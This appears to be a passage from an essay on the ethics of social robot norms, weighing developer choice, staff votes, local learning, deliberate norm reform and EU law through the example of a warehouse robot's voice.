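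The usual objection is paternalism, or overriding someone's choice for his own good. Liberals have argued since John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) that adults may live as they like, even badly, if they don't harm others. A developer who disapproves of swearing could make a robot that ignores any command containing a swearword. Staff would then have to avoid swearing when they give it commands, although their swearing hurts nobody.

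This objection is weaker against a developer who rejects the masculine voice, because the choice also affects the two women who lead shifts. Mill's principle protects a worker's choices about his own life, but whether he listens to his shift leader affects her too. A developer who gives this reason should still have some evidence that the voice harms these women, and the evidence that people carry habits over from machines to each other is weak.

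A bigger worry is that developers may know little about the places where their robots will work. In *What Norms Are Social Robots Reflecting?*, Tanqueray and Larsson (2023) looked at how developers make such decisions. Tanqueray spent a week observing the 2021 conference on human-robot interaction, a leading meeting in the field, which took place online. She also interviewed three experts for one to two hours each.

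The experts knew of no law or guideline that informed their designs except the European Union's data protection regulation. One joked that his robot had a button because the law required it, and he didn't know why. Another compared herself with a doctor, who must follow strict rules but can also rely on them for guidance. At the conference, one team reported that a British standard for ethical robot design matched neither roboticists' practice nor users' idea of an ethical robot.

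Developers relied on each other instead. They shared code and looked to the conference for solutions they could use, and one interviewee tried out her ideas on her colleagues, more often during the pandemic. When they needed outside advice, they usually went to an institution. A team building robots for children in hospital asked medical staff what they needed and later showed them a prototype, though it also asked the children. One interviewee described his task as working out how a robot can best get the information a medical researcher wants. A developer taking this approach to the warehouse robot would probably start by asking the managers.

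Tanqueray and Larsson connect these habits with what Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein call the "privilege hazard", which means that people with good education and credentials often struggle to see how an arrangement harms others. Sharing solutions can spread one team's blind spot. If a team uses a masculine voice for instructions and ten other teams reuse its code, the voice will reach workplaces where nobody considered which voice to use.

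Three interviews and one online conference can't establish how developers in general behave, and Tanqueray and Larsson ask for more research. Their interviews took place before the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, so developers may know more about the law now. The study does show that experts can make decisions about norms without expertise in norms. A psychologist or sociologist on the team would help, but wouldn't know this warehouse either.

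### The majority of users

If the staff vote, the masculine voice wins by 28 to 12. One advantage of a vote is that the people who will have to listen to the voice choose it. It also gives every worker the same say, and everyone can understand how the company reached its decision.

In *Democracy in America* (1835), Alexis de Tocqueville warned that a majority can impose its interests on everyone else, which philosophers call the tyranny of the majority. John Stuart Mill added that people may hold a popular opinion only because hardly anyone questions it, and called such opinions "dead dogma". Majorities once supported racial segregation in the United States and thought women unfit to vote. If those majorities had chosen norms for robots, the robots would have helped enforce both views.

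Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem, because it gives whoever chose the original setting more influence than most of the voters. Suppose the robot arrives with a masculine voice and 80% of the 40 staff must agree to change it. Nine people can then block a feminine voice even if the other 31 want it. If the robot arrived with a feminine voice, the 28 who prefer a masculine voice would be four votes short of changing it.

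A better answer is to limit what the majority may decide. The staff could vote on how loudly the robot speaks and whether it says good morning, but not on whether it gives women worse jobs. A masculine voice is a harder case because it looks like a matter of taste but may affect how staff treat their shift leaders. The company could at least hold a discussion before the vote, as Mill would have wanted. Some of the 28 may never have thought about why they prefer a masculine voice.

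In the picture surveys of Malle and colleagues, people supply the norms themselves instead of voting on options that somebody else has drawn up. Two assistants group typed answers that mean the same thing, such as "read" and "read a book". The designers then rank the answers for each place by how many people gave them, mix the most common ones with norms from other places, and ask a second group which apply. To measure how strong a norm is, they can use a graded list of words, which for prohibitions runs from "frowned upon" to "forbidden".

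In the first study, an average of 77% of participants typed the most common prescription for a place, but no more than about a fifth typed the tenth most common. Agreement was much higher when people only had to recognise a norm. But they also accepted about half of the prescriptions from other places, so a ready-made list may make people look more committed to a rule than they are.

The ranking favours norms that come to many people's minds. A rule that matters greatly to a few workers, such as facing a deaf colleague when speaking to him, might never reach the top ten. The method also collects rules about actions and would miss many assumptions. People shown a picture of a loading bay would not type "take orders from men", even if this assumption influenced half the staff. The participants in these studies were online workers, who could say what people do in a library but not what the staff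 of a particular warehouse expect.

### The group a robot learns from

A robot could instead learn from the people around it. This can correct outsiders' mistakes, such as a British engineer's belief that Dutch friends greet each other with a handshake. It also lets a robot adapt to differences not recorded in any survey, such as those between the day shift and the night shift.

But a robot can learn a prejudice without anyone stating it. Suppose the warehouse robot tries both voices and records how soon people start each task. On average, they start after 20 seconds when the voice is masculine and 25 seconds when it is feminine. A program that rewards speed will settle on the masculine voice, although no engineer told it to prefer men and no worker had to admit to a bias. At 200 instructions a day, the masculine voice saves about 17 minutes, so a manager who looks only at the results will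 see that the robot has become more efficient.

Adapting to each person could make this worse. Lena Fiedler, in *What's appropriate?!*, discusses robots in parks and streets, where they meet people with very different manners. She thinks a fixed set of norms will suit some groups and exclude others, for instance if the robot always speaks German and calls everyone "sir or madam". But a robot that adapts to each person may rely on stereotypes and speak German to an elderly woman but English to a person of colour. In the warehouse, a robot that chose the most effective voice for each worker would use a masculine one with the workers who listen least to women.

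A robot that learns norms locally also picks up those that people follow but privately dislike. Workers can in principle correct the robot, but a new employee who dislikes its masculine voice may not want to be the only one who complains.

Designers can let a robot learn some things and not others. The warehouse robot could learn how loudly to speak and when not to interrupt, but keep the same voice. This kind of local learning seems sensible, but developers or managers still have to decide which features the robot may learn.

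### The people a norm disadvantages

The two women who lead shifts know things relevant to the voice that their colleagues may not, such as who asks a man to confirm their instructions. People disadvantaged by a norm usually have more reason to think about it than people who benefit. A team of designers might think it merely polite for a robot receptionist to ask visitors to uncover their faces, unless somebody on the team knew a woman who wears a face veil.

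Fiedler argues that a widely accepted norm can still be unjust, and that robots shouldn't copy oppressive norms. This supports giving extra weight to the people a norm harms, but it doesn't establish how much. If the two shift leaders had a veto, they could overrule 28 people, who might reasonably ask for a justification.

It may also be unclear which group is at a disadvantage. Years of noise often damage people's hearing at high frequencies first, so some older workers might find a feminine voice harder to follow, and they would have a fair complaint too. The two women may also disagree, since one might want the robot to have a feminine voice and the other might fear that staff would joke about it and then about her.

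So a right to a reasoned answer seems better than a general veto. The company would have to say what it had done about each serious complaint. It might find a voice that satisfies both groups, such as a fairly low feminine one, or also show each instruction on a screen. A veto is easier to defend where a norm would exclude someone altogether, as it might exclude the veiled visitor from the building.

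### Later staff

If a fifth of the warehouse staff leave each year, only about 13 of the original 40 will remain after five years. By then, most of the people taking orders from the robot will have had no say in its voice, no matter which of the present groups chose it.

Nobody can ask these people what they want, and a guess will probably reflect what present staff want. If they get used to the robot's voice after they arrive, their approval will be weak evidence that it was a good choice. A company can respect their interests without guessing by making choices that are easy to reverse. That means taking more care over the robot's body than its voice, which is easier to replace.

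Reversible choices also let a later manager change the robot for the worse. If the company chooses a feminine voice this year, someone who finds it irritating could switch it off next year without telling anyone. The company could require a public explanation for any change, which would slow bad changes without preventing good ones.

### Should robots promote better norms on purpose?

So far the company has tried to find out which norms people have or want. It could instead use the robot to change them, for instance by choosing a feminine voice *because* most of the staff prefer a masculine one. In 2016, Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin asked whether it is acceptable for companion robots to nudge their users towards justice. As an example, they used the principles of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that everyone should have the same basic liberties and that inequalities should benefit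 the worst off. A robot built on such principles might encourage a child to share her toys with a playmate who has none.

Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, tested a robot that openly challenges sexism. They showed videos to 311 pupils aged 10 to 15 at a Swedish school. In each video, a robot head called Sara, with a feminine face and voice, tells two young people about studying robotics. It says it would especially like to work with girls, because "the future is too important to be left to men". One of them, a young man, insults the robot, and in the version for older pupils he adds that girls belong in the kitchen.

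The researchers randomly assigned each pupil to see one of three replies, in which Sara refused to respond, argued that teams of men and women make better robots, or returned the insult and said it wouldn't want to work with him anyway. Many digital assistants with feminine voices follow the norm that women should be polite and put up with rudeness. Sara's argument and insult both broke that norm.

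Girls rated the robot as most expert, trustworthy and caring when it argued, and lowest on all three when it refused to respond. Boys' ratings didn't differ significantly between the replies. Pupils also stated their agreement with several statements before and after the video, from 0 (strong disagreement) to 4 (strong agreement). These averages changed significantly:

| Pupils | Sara's reply | Statement | Before | After |
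|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | Argument | Girls find computer science harder than boys do | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| Girls | Insult | It is important to encourage girls to study it | 2.57 | 2.89 |
| Girls | Insult | I want to learn more about robotics | 2.42 | 2.00 |
| Boys | Argument | I want to learn more about robotics | 2.56 | 2.20 |
| Boys | Refusal to respond | I want to learn more about robotics | 2.68 | 2.35 |

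The fall in boys' bias is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. Four statements, three replies and two sexes make 24 comparisons, so even if the videos had no effect, about one result would be significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Winkle and colleagues also don't report testing whether boys who heard the argument changed more than boys who heard the other replies. The robot was meant to interest pupils in robotics, but their interest tended to fall whichever reply it gave.

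In *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, Winkle, Jackson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 225 adults from universities: 66 in the United States, 82 in Sweden and 77 in Japan. The robot was again more credible when it argued than when it refused to respond (Bayes factor of about 8). This held for both men and women, and there was evidence against the effect differing between countries. The researchers say that the argument also made the robot more credible than the insult did, but their own comparison of these two replies was inconclusive.

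This time the robot had no meaningful effect on bias. Winkle and colleagues suggest that adults may change their minds less quickly than children, and point out that a real change in attitudes would probably take many meetings. The earlier change in the boys may also have been a fluke. In either case, trusting a robot that challenges a norm is different from changing the norm. Neither experiment asked participants what they thought other people believed about women, so the researchers couldn't have detected a change in those expectations.

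The adults also chose how the robot should react to such abuse in general. They could have it avoid the subject, hit back, or show understanding for the man's feelings, with or without an apology. Understanding without an apology was the most popular choice in all three countries. No woman in Sweden or the United States chose the apology, but about 24% of the women in Japan did. A company that wanted to follow the views of the people disadvantaged by a norm would therefore get different advice in different countries.

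A robot may also have less authority to challenge people if it seems female. Winkle's team reports that *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance* (Jackson, Williams and Smith, 2020) found people more willing to accept a refusal from a robot that seemed male. If so, a feminine voice in the warehouse might irritate the most biased staff and do little to change them.

### Persuasion or manipulation

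Even if a robot improved people's norms, one could object that it had manipulated them by bypassing their judgment. Sara's argument seems acceptable in this respect, because it gave the young man a reason that he could examine and reject. The researchers also gave Sara a feminine appearance, partly because people are more easily persuaded by someone who resembles them. The influence of this resemblance is harder for a girl to notice, and it gives her no reason to study robotics. Sara's claim about mixed teams also simplified the research behind it, which Winkle and colleagues describe as evidence that such teams are more likely to develop innovative and profitable technology.

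Supporters of deliberate reform can reply that a robot influences people whatever its makers do. Any voice the warehouse robot is given, whether masculine, feminine or neither, might affect the staff's attitudes. A robot that ignores sexist abuse may also make the abuse seem acceptable. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, criticised digital assistants for this in 2019.

This reply works well for features that a robot must have, but less well for those the company could leave out, such as a daily remark about equality. It also doesn't settle who may choose the direction. A company that can use a robot to reduce sexism can use the same robot to praise workers who skip their breaks, and its managers may sincerely think that both are improvements.

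The company should therefore tell the staff what it is doing. It could announce that it has chosen a feminine voice because people tend to take masculine voices more seriously, and invite objections. If the voice changes attitudes only while nobody knows its purpose, the company is relying on its workers' ignorance and should stop. An announcement at least lets staff argue about the choice, though it doesn't make the influence harmless, since those who disagree still have to work with the robot.

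Openness may also work better when a robot objects to an improper request. Mott, Smith and colleagues tested this in *We Don't Ask Such Things*. They showed 200 online participants videos in which a worker waits for his colleague to leave the room, then asks a robot to do something wrong, such as tamper with her payment or help with a prank. The robot's reply was blunt, formally polite, chummy or so vague that it hardly seemed to object. Participants preferred the direct replies, and some found the indirect ones uncanny or irritating. The result matches that of an earlier laboratory experiment with 31 students. However, the robot in the videos had a masculine voice, and people might judge the same directness differently in a feminine one.

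Hanson, Briggs and colleagues argue in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* that a robot that refuses a command should also give its moral reason. In their experiment, someone tells a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup at a person. The cup is empty or contains water or hot coffee, so the nine commands differ in how wrong they are and how hard for the robot to carry out. Participants' choices suggested that the robot should always mention the moral reason, but only sometimes its physical limits. If a worker told the warehouse robot to ignore a shift leader because she is a woman, it should say that this would be unfair. If it said only that its task list is locked, the worker might think it would otherwise agree.

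### What the proposed remedies can do

Critics and designers of norm-compliant robots have proposed several remedies. Each one helps with a different difficulty.

| Remedy | Helps with | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Design the robot together with its users | Developers who don't know the workplace; paternalism | Prejudices that most users share |
| Include people whom a norm disadvantages | Majority rule; designers' blind spots | Disagreements among these people |
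| Ask whether people endorse a norm or only follow it | Norms that people privately dislike | Prejudices that people sincerely hold or don't notice |
| Keep retraining the robot | Outdated norms | Bad norms that are still current |
| Review the norms on fixed dates | Outdated norms; later staff who had no say | Reviewers who have got used to the robot |
| Make the robot neutral | Favouring one group's norms | Choices that have no neutral option |
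| Let the robot ask each user | Paternalism; differences between users | Effects on everyone else |

Shared design depends on who turns up and who feels able to speak. If a company holds its meetings during the day, it won't hear from the night shift. If managers attend, workers may say what they think the managers want to hear. People from marginalised groups may also get tired of explaining the same problem to every design team, so the company should pay them for this work and show them what changed as a result.

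Focus groups are a doubtful way to find out whether people endorse a norm, because each person answers in front of the others. The company could begin by asking each worker, in a private questionnaire, which voice they would choose, whether they would mind the other one, and which voice they think most colleagues would choose. Suppose that 28 people asked for a masculine voice in an open meeting, but only 15 do so in private, while most of them guess that about 30 would. Showing everyone these totals might quickly settle the matter. If 28 people also ask for it in private, the company can rule out that they were only going along with the group, but it still has to decide whether to follow their preference.

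Retraining can keep a robot up to date if its designers know how quickly to react to new evidence, which is hard to judge while a norm is changing. Retraining doesn't show whether the new norm is better, and the new data may partly reflect the robot's own influence on the staff.

A scheduled review is slower, but it makes particular people responsible for asking whether a norm is still acceptable. The company could have the voice setting expire every two years unless a committee renews it and gives reasons. The committee should include somebody who joined the company after the robot was introduced and somebody from outside it, since people who have worked with the robot for years may no longer notice its voice.

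Neutrality is hard to achieve, however attractive it sounds. Winkle and colleagues note that people see a gender even in robots with few signs of one, and that an ambiguous humanoid robot may make them more uneasy. The warehouse robot could avoid the problem by showing its instructions on a screen, though this would be harder for workers who read slowly or have their hands full. A front-desk robot can't avoid the problem by skipping greetings, because many visitors will find that rude.

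If the robot asks each worker which voice he wants, it respects his choice, but most of the orders will still come in a masculine voice. Questions can also change what people find acceptable. People became more tolerant of knocking over a computer after Pepper asked which one to knock over. Similarly, a robot that asks "Would you prefer a man's voice?" might suggest that a man's voice is a normal thing to want in a boss.

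Designers could also start from values instead of existing norms. Fiedler recommends a framework by Philip Brey and Brandt Dainow that builds six values into a design: human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability. She also recommends an approach by Zhu and others, based on Martha Nussbaum's philosophy, in which designers consider what a robot enables people to do or become. Either approach would give the designers grounds to reject a norm that everyone in the warehouse accepts. But the values can conflict, as agency and fairness do when workers choose a masculine voice. Fiedler also concedes that both approaches are still largely conceptual.

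None of these remedies is enough alone, but some work well together. In the warehouse, a private questionnaire, paid advice from the women who lead shifts and a setting that expires would cost little and would together deal with most of the difficulties except sincere prejudice. For that, the company needs a rule that its staff can't overturn by vote.

### Public rules

Laws against discrimination can supply such a rule, and public authorities also make more specific rules for robots. Some of these affect manners by accident. Fiedler points out that robots in traffic may use sound signals only as warnings, and that a robot needs a special permit to speak. Regulators were presumably thinking of horns rather than greetings, but the effect is that a delivery robot on the street may not say hello without a permit.

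City councils can also decide whether robots may enter a public space. In December 2021, Toronto's council voted to keep delivery robots off pavements after advocates for disabled people warned that the machines could obstruct or endanger them. A simple poll might have produced a different result, since most pedestrians can easily step around a small robot, but the council gave more weight to those who can't. A ban also settles the question before people have developed customs around the robots, so the city learns nothing about how those customs would have turned out.

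The European Union's AI Act deals with two of the problems in the warehouse. It prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires companies that make high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and employers to inform workers before using such a system. The high-risk category includes systems that allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, so it could cover a robot that gives the heavy jobs to whoever worked fastest last week, but probably not one that hands out the same jobs in a fixed order.

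Even where the duty to monitor applies, its purpose is to check whether a system still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A manufacturer could fulfil this duty while its robot kept using greetings that everyone else had dropped. Lawmakers can reasonably leave greetings to the people who use the robot. A voice that makes it harder for women to lead is more serious, and a company that relies on a regulator to notice it may leave the problem uncorrected for a long time.
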